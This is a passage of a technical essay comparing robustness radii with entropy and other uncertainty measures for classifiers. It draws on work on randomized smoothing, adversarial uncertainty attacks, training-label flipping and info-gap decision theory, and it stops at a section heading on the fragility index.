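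Other researchers combine scores for similar reasons. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) keeps a confidence score for finding misclassified inputs and adds information for spotting inputs from outside the training distribution. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) draws almost the same inference as the Ghent papers, but about two uncertainty measures. Combining them identifies unreliable predictions better than using either alone, which the paper takes as a sign that they capture "complementary failure signals". However, the average risk falls only from 0.607 for the better measure to 0.596, which is less than the reported margin of 0.016.

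With two classes, entropy and the global radius together contain the same information as entropy and p(f), unless the classes tie. Entropy determines the margin, the radius determines the gap Δ between the joint probabilities, and dividing Δ by the margin gives p(f). On the ten two-class datasets, any gain from adding the global radius to entropy therefore comes from knowing how common the input is. Averaging the entropy and p(f) rankings might still do better or worse than the published combination, because it uses that information differently.

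This argument does not cover the local radius, which also depends on the separate probabilities of each feature value. Testing whether the local radius adds information specific to robustness would require comparing three combinations on the same splits: entropy with the local radius, entropy with p(f), and entropy with the entropy of a second classifier trained on a bootstrap sample. The last would show how much of the gain comes from averaging two noisy estimates of the same kind. If the local radius helped more than both alternatives, and its advantage grew as the data shifted, that would be good evidence that it adds such information.

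The Ghent papers do not report these comparisons, and no other group appears to have made them with a robustness radius. The Ghent papers also do not report how the combinations perform with scarce or noisy data, where a radius should help most. In December, Detavernier and De Bock proposed combining more than two measures and using the learned weights to see which measures are useful. In September 2026, they still listed combinations with their newer radii as future work. Lassance and De Bock describe the existing evidence more cautiously than the March paper, saying that a combination "sometimes" tracks accuracy better than either measure alone.

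## Perturbing the input or the training data instead

The radii described so far keep the input fixed and change the learned distribution. One can also keep the classifier fixed and define the radius as the smallest change to the input that produces a different class. A third option is to change the training data and train again, so that the radius is the smallest number of training cases one has to relabel, remove or add to change the prediction. Changes in the input matter to a hospital with an unreliable thermometer, and changes in the training data matter to one with errors in its old records.

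In the small model, the simplest way to change an input is to replace one feature value. Replacing the first value with c turns X and Z into (c,u) and Y into (c,v), both of which the classifier assigns to class 2. All three inputs are therefore one replacement away from a different class, although Z has a different entropy from X and Y, and all three have different global radii. Numerical features allow a finer comparison, because one can measure how far an input has to move to change class.

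### Distance to a straight boundary

A logistic classifier with two classes multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the sum s into a probability:

s = w·x + b

p(class 1|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

It predicts class 1 when s is positive, so the boundary between the classes is where s = 0. With two features, this is a straight line. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the distance from an input to this boundary as

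d(x) = |s| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. No smaller change can alter the prediction.

Since s is the natural logarithm of the odds for class 1, the odds in favour of the predicted class are e^(‖w‖d). The weights are the same for every input, so a greater distance always means higher odds and lower entropy. The distance therefore ranks inputs exactly as entropy and the odds-ratio radius do, since r_COR = 1 − e^(−‖w‖d). With weights of 3 and 4, for example, ‖w‖ is 5, so an input with odds of 16 to 1 is 0.55 from the boundary and one with odds of 64 to 1 is 0.83 away.

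The result does not depend on how one measures distance. For example, if distance is the largest change in any single feature, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, which is also the same for every input. Distance and entropy also share a weakness. An input far beyond all the training data on the class 1 side has a large distance and an entropy near 0, although the classifier has learned nothing about that region.

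With three or more classes, each pair of classes has its own boundary and its own divisor. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that if all the divisors are equal, the distance to the boundary is proportional to the logit margin (the gap between the two highest logits). Ranking inputs by distance then gives the same order as ranking them by r_COR. With such a classifier, K would therefore be furthest from the boundary, followed by M and then L, whereas by entropy M is the most reliable and K the least.

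### A radius from noisy copies

The boundary of a deep network is curved, and computing the exact distance to it is intractable. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by using a different classifier, which they build from the network. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to copies of the input, has the network classify each copy, and returns the most frequent class. If p_A is the probability of that class among the noisy copies and p_B is the probability of the runner-up, this smoothed prediction cannot change within a distance of

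R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the proof for two classes, the network that would lose the most votes when the input moves is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the move. If the input moves a distance δ, its share of votes for class A falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ), which reaches one half at the radius δ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 80% gives a radius of 0.42, and 99% gives 1.16.

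With two classes, R therefore ranks inputs exactly as the entropy of the vote shares does. But these shares can differ from the network's probabilities for the original input. A network can give one class a probability of 0.99 on the original input and still assign 40% of the noisy copies to another class.

With three classes, even the entropy of the votes can rank predictions differently from R. If the probabilities of K, L and M were vote shares, their radii would be 0.34σ, 0.14σ and 0.36σ. The margin ranks the three in the same order, but r_COR and entropy do not.

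R is a guaranteed radius rather than a measured distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, but a particular smoothed classifier may keep its prediction much further out. R equals the true distance for a linear classifier. For other classifiers, two inputs with the same vote shares have the same R even if one is much further from the boundary. R is therefore closely related to the class probabilities partly because it uses no other information about the network.

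### Margin and steepness in deep networks

In a deep network, the distance to the boundary depends on both the margin and how quickly the margin shrinks as the input changes. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) states a theorem in which the ratio of the logit margin to the local steepness controls the radius. Suppose one input has a logit margin of 4 that shrinks by 40 per unit of distance, and another has a margin of 1 that shrinks by 2. If these rates stay constant, the first input is 0.1 from the boundary and the second is 0.5. With two classes, their entropies are 0.13 and 0.84 bits, so the input that looks more certain is five times as close to the boundary.

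Nothing in theory limits this disagreement. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin at a point and still change arbitrarily steeply nearby. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how closely confidence follows distance in trained networks.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) changed images in six mild ways, such as rotating them by two degrees or compressing them. For each image, they recorded the share of changed copies that kept the predicted class. The rank correlation between this share and the logit margin was 0.40 to 0.68, depending on the network and dataset, with a mean of 0.55. When they held the highest class probability constant, the mean correlation fell to 0.07. They conclude that stability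 under these changes is mostly confidence in another form.

Their explanation starts from the fact that changing an image can change the predicted class only if the original logit margin is at most √2 times the distance the logits move. The margin is already known from the original image, so stability can add information about errors only if the logits of wrong predictions move differently from those of right predictions with similar logits. On unaltered test images, there was little difference. Given a right and a wrong prediction with similar margins, the distance the logits moved identified the wrong one 51.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

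Kalita and Singh also used the inequality to guarantee stability from the margin alone. They measured how far the six changes moved the logits of 1,000 unlabelled images and set a threshold that few of the moves exceeded. If a new image's margin is above the threshold, the six changes are very unlikely to alter its predicted class. This guarantee requires the new images to resemble the unlabelled ones, so a distribution shift can invalidate it.

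A score that combined stability with the change in confidence was worse at finding errors than the highest class probability. Averaged over 16 combinations of network and dataset, the score ranked a right prediction above a wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 88% for the probability, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The score was better than the margin on images with added noise, but not on kinds of shift that were absent from training.

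*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) found more support for a radius. Yan and Weng estimated the distance to the decision boundary instead of testing a few fixed changes. Their fastest method follows one direction of attack and divides the gap between two logits by the rate at which the gap shrinks, which makes it a practical version of the ratio of margin to steepness. On CIFAR-10, with an ordinarily trained network, the distance found by a slower search ranked right predictions above wrong ones 92.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the highest probability. On ImageNet, with a network trained by their method, the distance did worse than the highest probability, at 84.7% against 86.8%.

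The two studies are compatible, because a worst-case distance can reveal a nearby boundary that six mild changes miss. But Yan and Weng's ImageNet result shows that this extra information doesn't always help. They also do not report how closely the two rankings agree, so their results are better evidence about finding errors than about whether distance correlates with entropy.

A larger radius does not make a classifier's predictions more reliable either. In one of Yan and Weng's networks, the median radius was about five times as large for right predictions as for wrong ones. After adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately altered inputs correctly, the median rose by a factor of 3.7 for right predictions and 2.9 for wrong ones, but the radius became no better at separating the two.

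*ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 0.39 between a distance score and either entropy or the highest probability. The score measures distance from the typical internal representation of each class, not from the decision boundary. Combining distance with probability did not help find errors, even though the correlation was only moderate. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the part of the distance unrelated to confidence may be mostly noise. A low correlation between two measures therefore does not prove that the second adds anything useful.

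Ngnawé and colleagues made the most direct comparison of margin and distance, using 32 adversarially trained networks. For each of 10,000 test images, they used an attack to search for the nearest boundary point. They then compared the ranking of images by distance to that point with the ranking by logit margin, using Kendall's correlation. This is the share of image pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. Without ties, a correlation of 0.75 means the rankings agree on 87.5% of pairs, and 0.28 means they agree on 64%.

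For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network that uses each image's internal representation to predict the distance. This raised the correlations from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62, so the representations contained information about distance that the logit margin did not.

These high correlations may not extend to ordinary networks. Ngnawé and colleagues doubt that the distance is meaningful for those networks, because almost every image is close to a boundary. They also compared distance with the logit margin, not with entropy. Margin and entropy need not rank images the same way when there are more than two classes, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have ten and a hundred.

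An earlier study, *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020), sorted test images into ten equal groups by the size of the smallest attack that changed the prediction. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, accuracy and average confidence both rose with the size of the attack needed. Confidence was always higher than accuracy, and the gap was generally largest for images near the decision boundary, although on ImageNet the group nearest the boundary was relatively well calibrated. The predicted probabilities for images near the boundary also varied more between training runs, which suggests that the same images are often sensitive to changes in both the input and the training.

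Margins are also useful when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* found margin scores based on the logits more reliable than several popular scores. It tested them on three kinds of error at once: ordinary mistakes, mistakes on familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, and inputs from classes the network never learned. The network cannot label an input of the last kind correctly, however far the input is from a boundary. The margin scores require neither the training data nor a search for the boundary, but these experiments do not test whether the margin measures distance to it.

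### Changing the score without changing the class

A small change to an input can alter its entropy even if the predicted class stays the same. In the logistic classifier with weights of 3 and 4, moving an input by 0.14 can double or halve the odds of class 1. An input with odds of 16 to 1 can therefore move to odds anywhere from 8 to 1 to 32 to 1. The prediction remains class 1, but its entropy ranges from 0.50 to 0.20 bits. r_COR ranges from 0.875 to 0.969, so a robustness radius calculated from the same probabilities is also vulnerable to small input changes.

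*On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2025) credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first study of deliberate changes of this kind. Their attack makes right predictions look uncertain and wrong ones look certain, without changing any predicted class. A user who checks only the classes would not notice the attack, but a hospital that sends uncertain cases to a specialist would send the wrong patients.

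Ledda and colleagues measure the "uncertainty span", the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach by changing each input by a fixed small amount. With two classes, the distance to the boundary determines the upper end of this range. Entropy can rise to its maximum of 1 bit if and only if the boundary is within the attacker's reach. The distance does not determine the lower end, because the lowest values lie away from the boundary.

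They tested 23 adversarially trained networks and excluded one from their conclusions because their attacks were unreliable against it. For the 14 remaining CIFAR-10 networks, the average span was between 15% and 40% of the highest possible entropy. For the eight ImageNet networks, it was between 20% and 33%, but the permitted change to the input was smaller. In a separate test of labelling every pixel in an image, the average span was 87% for an ordinary network and 8% for an adversarially trained one. Those two networks also had different designs, so training may not explain the whole difference.

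Adversarial training itself raises entropy. In the idealized two-class model that Ledda and colleagues analyse, the classifier assigns probability z − β(2z − 1) to a class whose true probability is z, where β measures the strength of the attack. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the classifier gives 0.82, and the entropy is 0.68 bits instead of 0.47. Consistent with this, 21 of the 23 networks in the experiments were underconfident on unaltered images. Their entropy is harder to manipulate, but it overstates the uncertainty.

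Attacks that do change the class can also make entropy misleading. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) reports that networks' wrong predictions on attacked images often have low entropy, and that the entropy falls further as the attack becomes stronger. Stability adds information in this case. At the smallest attack strength Kalita and Singh tried, their stability score ranked an original image above an attacked one 83% of the time. The highest probability did so only 37% of the time, which means the network was usually more confident about the attacked image. An attacker who knows about the stability check can evade it, though fewer such attacks succeed in changing the class.

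One response is to train the network so that its uncertainty estimates change little under attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) does this for a network that assigns each class a positive amount of evidence and uses each class's share of the total as its probability. If an attack can change each amount by a factor of at most e^ρ, it can change the odds between two classes by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). It therefore cannot change a prediction with odds of 16 to 1 if ρ is below 1.39. The guarantee behind r_COR has the same form, except that there the odds change because the distribution changes, rather than the input.

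### Flipping a prediction by relabelling training cases

The effect of changing the training data can also be measured on average or in the worst case. A bootstrap ensemble measures how much the probabilities vary when the training sample varies at random. A worst-case measure is the smallest number of training cases that someone choosing them deliberately would have to change to reverse one prediction.

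Both numbers can be calculated for the small model. If the training set has 500 cases of each class, the counts match the model exactly, and the program adds no smoothing constant to them, the prediction at Y can be reversed by changing the labels of some cases with the value b from class 1 to class 2. Relabeling the 12 of these cases that also have the value v has the most effect per case. Once 34 cases have new labels, the retrained naive Bayes model predicts class 2 at Y.

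| Input | Cases to relabel | Share of training set | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 204 | 20.4% | 0.0008 |
| Z | 58 | 5.8% | 0.002 |
| Y | 34 | 3.4% | 0.009 |

The two measures give the same order as the global and local radii. Both depend on how many training cases support the estimates used for the input, but they describe very different changes. Relabeling 34 cases at random lowers the odds at Y, on average, only from 16 to 1 to about 10 to 1. A bootstrap sample would almost never reverse the prediction.

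Adding training data reduces mutual information but not the share of cases that must be relabeled to change the prediction. A large training set therefore protects against random variation in the sample but not against a systematic error that affects a fixed share of the labels.

For other classifiers, trying every subset of the training data would take far too long. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, use an approximation for logistic regression:

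1. Estimate how much relabelling each training case would change the predicted probability of the test case.
2. Sort the training cases by this effect.
3. Add up the effects, starting with the largest, until the total is enough to change the predicted class.
4. Relabel the selected cases, retrain and check whether the class really changes.

In one test, 1,000 of the 9,632 texts in a hate speech dataset were deliberately mislabelled. The classifier then marked a sentence praising people's heroism as hate speech. Correcting the label of one training text was enough to reverse that prediction.

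According to the paper's abstract, relabelling fewer than 2% of the training cases can always reverse a prediction, but the reported results are more modest. Across five datasets, the method proposed a set of training cases to relabel for 61% to 100% of the test cases, and retraining changed the prediction for 39% to 87% of them. A failure does not show that a prediction is robust, because the approximation may have missed a set that works. When the method succeeds, the size of the set is only an upper limit on the smallest number of relabellings needed.

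Yang and colleagues also compared this size with the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. In the hate speech data, relabelling a few training cases reversed some very confident predictions. In some other datasets, the size of the set and the probability were highly correlated. The relation between set size and confidence therefore depends on the data, even for a two-class logistic classifier. For that classifier, distance to the boundary always ranks predictions in the same order as entropy, but set size can rank them differently because retraining moves the boundary, and some parts of the boundary depend on only a few training cases.

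The size of the set can also reveal problems that accuracy does not show. As Yang and colleagues raised the share of wrong training labels from 0 to 30%, accuracy hardly changed, but the average number of cases they had to relabel to reverse a prediction fell clearly. Many predictions were thus still right but easier to reverse.

A related paper, *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023), searches for the smallest set of cases whose removal reverses a prediction. Yang and colleagues found that relabelling usually requires fewer cases than removal. Reversing the prediction at Y, for example, requires relabelling 34 cases or removing 71. Relabelling a case has a larger effect because it takes evidence from one class and adds it to the other.

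### Guarantees from voting

The searches above find changes that reverse a prediction, but they cannot prove that no smaller change would. In 2020, Levine and Feizi proposed a method that gives such a proof. It divides the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and takes a vote. A fixed rule assigns each case to a part using only the case's own content, so adding or removing one case changes one part and at most one vote.

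Suppose 100 classifiers vote 80 to 20 for class 1. Each changed vote reduces the lead of 60 by two, so it takes 30 changed votes to produce a tie. Adding or removing fewer than 30 training cases therefore cannot reverse the prediction, whatever those cases contain. This guarantee requires no assumption about how the classifiers learn.

With two classes, this guarantee ranks predictions by the size of the majority, as the entropy of the vote shares does, apart from ties caused by rounding. Randomized smoothing has the same property, although its votes come from noisy inputs instead of separate training sets. Either ranking can differ from one based on the entropy of a single classifier trained on all the data. The guarantee is also conservative, because it is calculated as if a single new case can reverse the vote of the classifier that receives it.

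### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even without any change to the data, several models can be almost equally accurate and still predict different classes for the same input. In 2020, Marx and colleagues proposed two measures of this disagreement across a dataset. One is the share of cases for which at least one model of nearly the best accuracy predicts a different class. The other is the largest share of predictions that would change if the user switched to a single such model. The same idea gives a radius for one prediction, which is the smallest loss of accuracy needed to find a model that assigns the input to another class.

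In 2022, Hsu and Calmon proposed a measure that uses the models' class probabilities. It resembles the mutual information of an ensemble, but it weights the models to maximize the mutual information instead of weighting them equally. If nine of ten models are certain of class 1 and the tenth is certain of class 2, equal weights give 0.469 bits, while Hsu and Calmon's measure gives half the weight to the tenth model and reaches 1 bit. The measure therefore reflects how strongly some of the models disagree, regardless of how many do.

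Like ordinary mutual information, this worst-case version can be positive even when all the models predict the same class, so a user who wants to know whether the choice of model could change the decision has to check the predicted classes too.

For two-class problems, *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) combines changes to the model with changes to the input. It averages the outputs of several models of similar accuracy and defines the ensemble margin as the distance of this average from one half. If the outputs are probabilities, the margin ranks inputs exactly as the ensemble's total uncertainty does. A local version also averages over slightly changed copies of the input, so its ranking can differ. One nearby copy that is classified differently barely affects this average, even though it means the input is close to the decision boundary.

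## Whether uncertainty and robustness are different kinds of quantity

The comparisons of rankings cannot settle the claim in Detavernier and De Bock's 2025 paper that uncertainty and robustness are "entirely different aspects of reliability". Two measures of the same quantity can produce different rankings, as when two faulty thermometers disagree about which room is warmer. Rankings can also match when the quantities differ, since ordering squares by side length gives the same result as ordering them by area. In March 2026, Detavernier and De Bock still concluded that uncertainty and robustness seem fundamentally different, both conceptually and in practice.

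### An estimate and a tolerance

In a December 2025 seminar, De Bock summarized their argument by saying that an uncertainty measure concerns how different the learned and true distributions are, while a radius concerns how different they can be. A radius is like the weight a bridge can carry, which an engineer can calculate without knowing or estimating how much traffic will cross it.

For a patient with features Y at hospital B, where a new laboratory method changed the data, the classifier's entropy is 0.323 bits. Under hospital B's actual distribution it is 0.991 bits, so the estimate is badly wrong. The global radius is 0.011, and contamination below 1.1% still cannot reverse the prediction. Labelled records from hospital B would refute the entropy estimate but not this tolerance, which follows arithmetically from the learned distribution.

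However, the entropy is just as exact as a description of the learned distribution. It can be wrong only when someone uses it to describe patients at hospital B, and the radius can be wrong in the same way when someone concludes from it that a prediction is safe there. The two numbers therefore differ less in exactness than the claims people usually base on them.

A second argument for a difference in kind is that a radius concerns the decision, while entropy concerns the whole probability distribution. For X, contamination must reach 23.1% to produce a tie between the classes, but only 1.9% to raise the entropy above half a bit. A doctor choosing between two treatments may care only about the first figure, while an insurer who sets a price from the probability cares about the second.

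But the figure of 1.9% is also a robustness radius, because it is the smallest contamination that breaks a requirement, in this case one about entropy instead of the predicted class. Some uncertainty measures, such as the zero-one measure of Hofman and colleagues, also depend on the decision. So whether a number concerns the decision does not determine whether it measures uncertainty or robustness.

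### What unlimited training data would change

Mutual information and the radius have different limits as the training set grows, so they cannot be the same quantity on different scales. In naive Bayes, every estimated probability approaches its value in the training distribution. All members of a bootstrap ensemble approach the same values, so their mutual information goes to zero. The radius approaches its value under the limiting probabilities, which is positive wherever one class is strictly the most likely.

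The next table shows this for Y. Its last column gives the size of the contamination as the number of class 2 cases with the features of Y that one would have to add for a tie.

| Training cases | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Global radius | Added cases for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.323 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.323 | 0.0009 | 0.011 | 113 |
| 100,000 | 0.323 | 0.00009 | 0.011 | 1,125 |

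The argument distinguishes the radius from mutual information but not from entropy, which also settles at a positive value. If one measures the perturbation in cases instead of as a share, the radius grows in proportion to the size of the training set while mutual information shrinks in inverse proportion, as one would expect if both reflected the amount of evidence. The radius in the fourth column stays constant only because its definition does not depend on the amount of data. Villanueva Llerena and Mauá instead based their perturbation on case counts.

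If the model's assumptions are correct and the data never shift, unlimited data remove all epistemic uncertainty, but the radius still differs between predictions. It describes how much error each prediction could withstand, even though no error is left. This fits the reading of the radius as a tolerance, like the load a bridge can carry whether or not there is traffic. A low radius is therefore not by itself a sign that anything is wrong.

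### One calculation read in two directions

The main argument that uncertainty and robustness are the same kind of quantity comes from credal classification. Credal classifiers and robustness radii both depend on the predicted class's smallest lead over any other class within a set of probability distributions. A credal classifier fixes the size of the set and checks whether this lead is positive, while the radius is the size at which the lead falls to zero. If a prediction has a radius of 0.15, a credal classifier returns one class with a set of size 0.1 and several with a set of size 0.2.

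The same relation appears in info-gap decision theory, a method for choosing between options when nobody knows how wrong the best estimate is. Ben-Haim (2010) surrounds the estimate with a family of growing sets and calculates how far they can grow before an option might produce an unacceptable result. The option that allows the most growth is the most robust. A classifier's robustness radius has the same form, since it measures how far the sets can grow before the predicted class might change.

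*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) compares info-gap theory with imprecise probability. An inspector must decide how many of 250 imported animals to test without knowing the probability that an animal is infected. Testing more animals costs more, but an undetected infection costs ten million units. If the inspector accepts an expected loss of up to three million, testing ten animals stays within that limit for infection probabilities up to 0.148%, which is higher than for any other number of tests. Conversely, if the infection probability could be anything up to 0.148%, testing ten animals gives the smallest worst-case expected loss, three million. Because the expected loss rises with the infection probability, the highest tolerable probability is the inverse function of the worst-case loss.

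Troffaes and Gosling prove that the two methods choose the same option whenever the best achievable worst-case loss equals the accepted loss and rises strictly from there. They also show that where this loss is flat, two options can have the same worst-case loss at the assumed size, even though one would fail at a slightly larger size and the other only at a much larger one. The info-gap calculation picks the one that fails later, and they expect any reasonable person to agree with that choice. Credal classification has the same limitation. With 5% contamination of every component, a credal classifier returns one class for both X and Z, although their local radii differ (0.284 and 0.174).

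Worst-case odds give a finer comparison than a yes-or-no answer. They are the lowest odds for class 1 under any distribution in the set. The table lists them for the three inputs when every naive Bayes component may be contaminated by the stated share.

| Contamination | X | Y | Z | Most to least reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 16 | 64 | Z, then X and Y tied |
| 2% | 12.7 | 4.4 | 18.3 | Z, X, Y |
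| 5% | 9.1 | 1.7 | 7.3 | X, Z, Y |
| 10% | 5.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | X, Z, Y |

Without contamination, the worst-case odds are the classifier's own odds, so they rank the inputs as entropy does. As the permitted contamination grows, predictions fall below even odds in the order of their local radii: Y at 7.4%, Z at 17.4% and X at 28.4%. X's worst-case odds overtake Z's at 3.6% contamination. In a two-class problem, entropy and the local radius therefore give the rankings at the two ends of a single scale. Worst-case odds at an assumed contamination lie between them and could equally well be called a measure of uncertainty or of robustness.

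Ranking by the radius commits a user to trusting X more than Z, because X would survive a larger error, even though someone who is sure that the contamination is at most 2% has a good reason to trust Z more. Ben-Haim uses crossing curves like those of X and Z to argue that his theory differs from the older rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. He concedes that an observer can always explain the choice of X as a worst-case choice by someone who expects a suitable amount of error. But he replies that decision makers cannot adjust their beliefs about the error just to make the outcome acceptable, and that those who have no belief about the error cannot apply the worst-case rule at all.

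Detavernier and De Bock likewise see it as an important advantage of radii that the user doesn't have to choose a "correct" size. The user can calculate radii and rank predictions by them without choosing a size, but setting a cutoff implies one. If a hospital sends the 10% of predictions with the smallest radii to a specialist, the implied size is the largest radius among those predictions. It is set by the hospital's budget rather than by a belief about how wrong the model is. A credal classifier of that size would return several classes for exactly the cases sent to the specialist.

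### Numbers with two readings

One can read the odds-ratio radius, r_COR, as either uncertainty or robustness, so the difference in kind must lie between the questions and not between the numbers. How likely a prediction is to be wrong and how much change it can withstand are different questions, even where the same calculation answers both. This is a weaker claim than "fundamentally different", and it means that calling a number a robustness measure gives no reason to expect new information from it.

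### What the guarantee leaves open

A radius, unlike entropy, guarantees that no smaller change in the distribution reverses the prediction. Lassance and De Bock conclude from this that a classifier with high robustness gives reliable predictions if the process behind the new data does.

The prediction at X has a global radius of 0.231, so it must remain the right choice if contamination is at most 10%. Yet up to 29% of the patients with these features could then belong to class 2, compared with 5.9% under the learned distribution. With 20% contamination, the share could reach 46%, and the prediction would still be the right choice. In a two-class problem, the guarantee is only that the predicted class is the more likely one. With ten classes the guarantee is even weaker, because the most likely class can be wrong in most cases.

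A user who needs to know how often a prediction will be wrong must therefore also estimate aleatoric uncertainty. This is a better reason to use both numbers than the gains from combining rankings, because it would hold even if those gains were zero. A prediction with a large radius and a high entropy is hard to improve on but still often wrong. A doctor would respond to such a prediction by ordering another test rather than retraining the classifier.

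The user also does not know the distance that the guarantee refers to, which is the distance between the learned distribution and the one at hospital B. But this distance is the same for every patient, so if it is small enough for the guarantee to cover Z, it is also small enough for the guarantee to cover X. The order of the radii is therefore meaningful even if their size is not.

But this is the order in which the guarantee stops holding, and predictions can change in a different order. If class 1 simply becomes rarer, X changes class before Z, although X's global radius is about four times as large. A different distance may also change the order in which the guarantee stops holding, and Lassance and De Bock acknowledge that the choice of distance remains somewhat arbitrary.

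Another objection is that every radius is calculated from the same possibly wrong model as the entropy. This is true, but the resulting error in some radii is bounded. Suppose the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, as total variation does, and the learned and true distributions are a distance e apart. Any distribution at distance r from the true one is then at most r + e from the learned one. So if both distributions give the same predicted class, the radius calculated from the learned distribution differs by at most e from the radius calculated from the true one.

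Hospital B is 0.095 from the learned distribution in total variation. The radius of X is 0.150 by this distance, so its true value must lie between 0.055 and 0.245, and it is 0.152. Entropy has no such bound, because a tiny change in the whole distribution can completely alter the class probabilities of a rare input. The entropy at Y roughly triples between the two hospitals. This mathematical difference is real, but not every radius has such a bound, and the bound is of little use when the radius is small, which is where it is most needed. The radius of Y is only 0.006, so an error of 0.095 could even reverse the prediction.

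### A search around a poor estimate

A similar objection is central to a long dispute about info-gap theory. Sniedovich (2012) argues in *Fooled by Local Robustness* that the theory's measure of robustness is a "radius of stability", which describes only the area around the estimate. He considers it utterly unsuitable when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can say which possibilities are likely. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that the measure is a simple instance of a worst-case model that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s.

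The criticism on Sniedovich's website is blunter. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* compares the estimate to a rumour and applies the rule "garbage in, garbage out" to argue that a decision from a model that starts with a wild guess cannot be assumed reliable without proof. Sniedovich does not object to the radius of stability itself. According to *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, it has worked well since at least the early 1960s for studying small perturbations of a given value.

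Ben-Haim replies that the sets around the estimate usually grow without limit, so the analysis is not confined to a neighbourhood. He adds that nobody assumes the estimate is correct, since the purpose of the analysis is to find out how wrong it can be. He describes the definition accurately, but the calculation still stops at the first failure. A global radius of 0.011 at Y means that one particular contamination of 1.1% produces a tie. It doesn't measure how many larger contaminations would also produce one, and many would not.

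With classifiers, the sets also cannot grow without limit, because contamination of 100% already includes every distribution. No global or local contamination radius exceeds 1/2, so a user who thinks that more than half of the new cases might come from an unknown source gets no guarantee for any prediction. Sniedovich is right that the radius cannot help much under uncertainty that severe, at least as a guarantee.

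A trained classifier is usually much better than a rumour, however. Its developers can test it on held-out cases, and its sampling errors shrink as the training set grows. Sniedovich's objection is weak against a radius that protects against such errors. It is stronger for distribution shift, where Detavernier and De Bock recommend the radius most strongly, because held-out cases from the old distribution provide no information about the new one. Their results with 50 training cases and 20% of the feature values replaced suggest that the ranking can remain useful even when the estimate is fairly poor. But that estimate still contained information about the classes, and the errors were random.

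### From a tolerance to a probability

Ben-Haim also defends robustness with what he calls proxy theorems. Under particular conditions, any change in a decision that increases its robustness also increases its probability of success, or at least does not reduce it. Someone can then maximize the probability of success by maximizing robustness, without knowing that probability, which could still be very small. For classifiers, the question is when a larger radius makes a reversal less likely.

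For random sampling error, one radius has this property. Suppose someone estimates the joint probabilities by counting each combination of class and features among n random cases. In a two-class problem, the estimated lead of the predicted class varies from sample to sample, with a variance of (p(f) − Δ²)/n, where Δ is the true lead. Hence

(lead ÷ its standard error)² = n × Δ² / (p(f) − Δ²)

Since Δ is p(f) × margin, the right side equals n times the chi-squared radius for the whole distribution. With 1,000 cases, the predicted class leads by 19 standard errors at X, 8.1 at Z and 3.2 at Y. Under the normal approximation, a larger chi-squared radius always means a smaller chance that a new sample would reverse the prediction. The approximation is rough for Y, which has only about 13 expected cases. The identity also does not hold exactly for naive Bayes, which estimates the feature values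 separately.

The contamination radius does not have this property. It is the same for Z and for the input (c,u), but the lead at (c,u) is only 6.6 standard errors. The chi-squared radius therefore suits a user who worries about sampling error, while the contamination radius suits one who fears that a fixed share of cases will come from an unknown source. Choosing a distance means making an assumption about which errors are comparable in size.

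The identity also shows that a tolerance differs little from a judgement of uncertainty. The chi-squared radius alone measures how much change a prediction can withstand. Multiplied by the number of cases, it measures how surprising a reversal would be, because the number of cases determines how large sampling errors tend to be. A radius becomes a judgement of reliability when combined with an assumption about how large errors tend to be. Uncertainty measures already rely on assumptions. Reading mutual information as epistemic uncertainty assumes that the ensemble reflects the plausible errors, and reading entropy as the total doubt assumes that the learned probabilities are right.

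For distribution shift, no formula supplies the missing assumption. Ben-Haim treats "how robust is robust enough?" as a value judgement that his theory can inform but not settle. For a classifier, the answer also depends partly on a matter of fact, which is how far data of this sort tend to move. Someone who sets a threshold without any view on how far the data might move has no grounds for calling the accepted predictions reliable, except that such predictions were usually right in the past.

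### The fragility index in clinical trials

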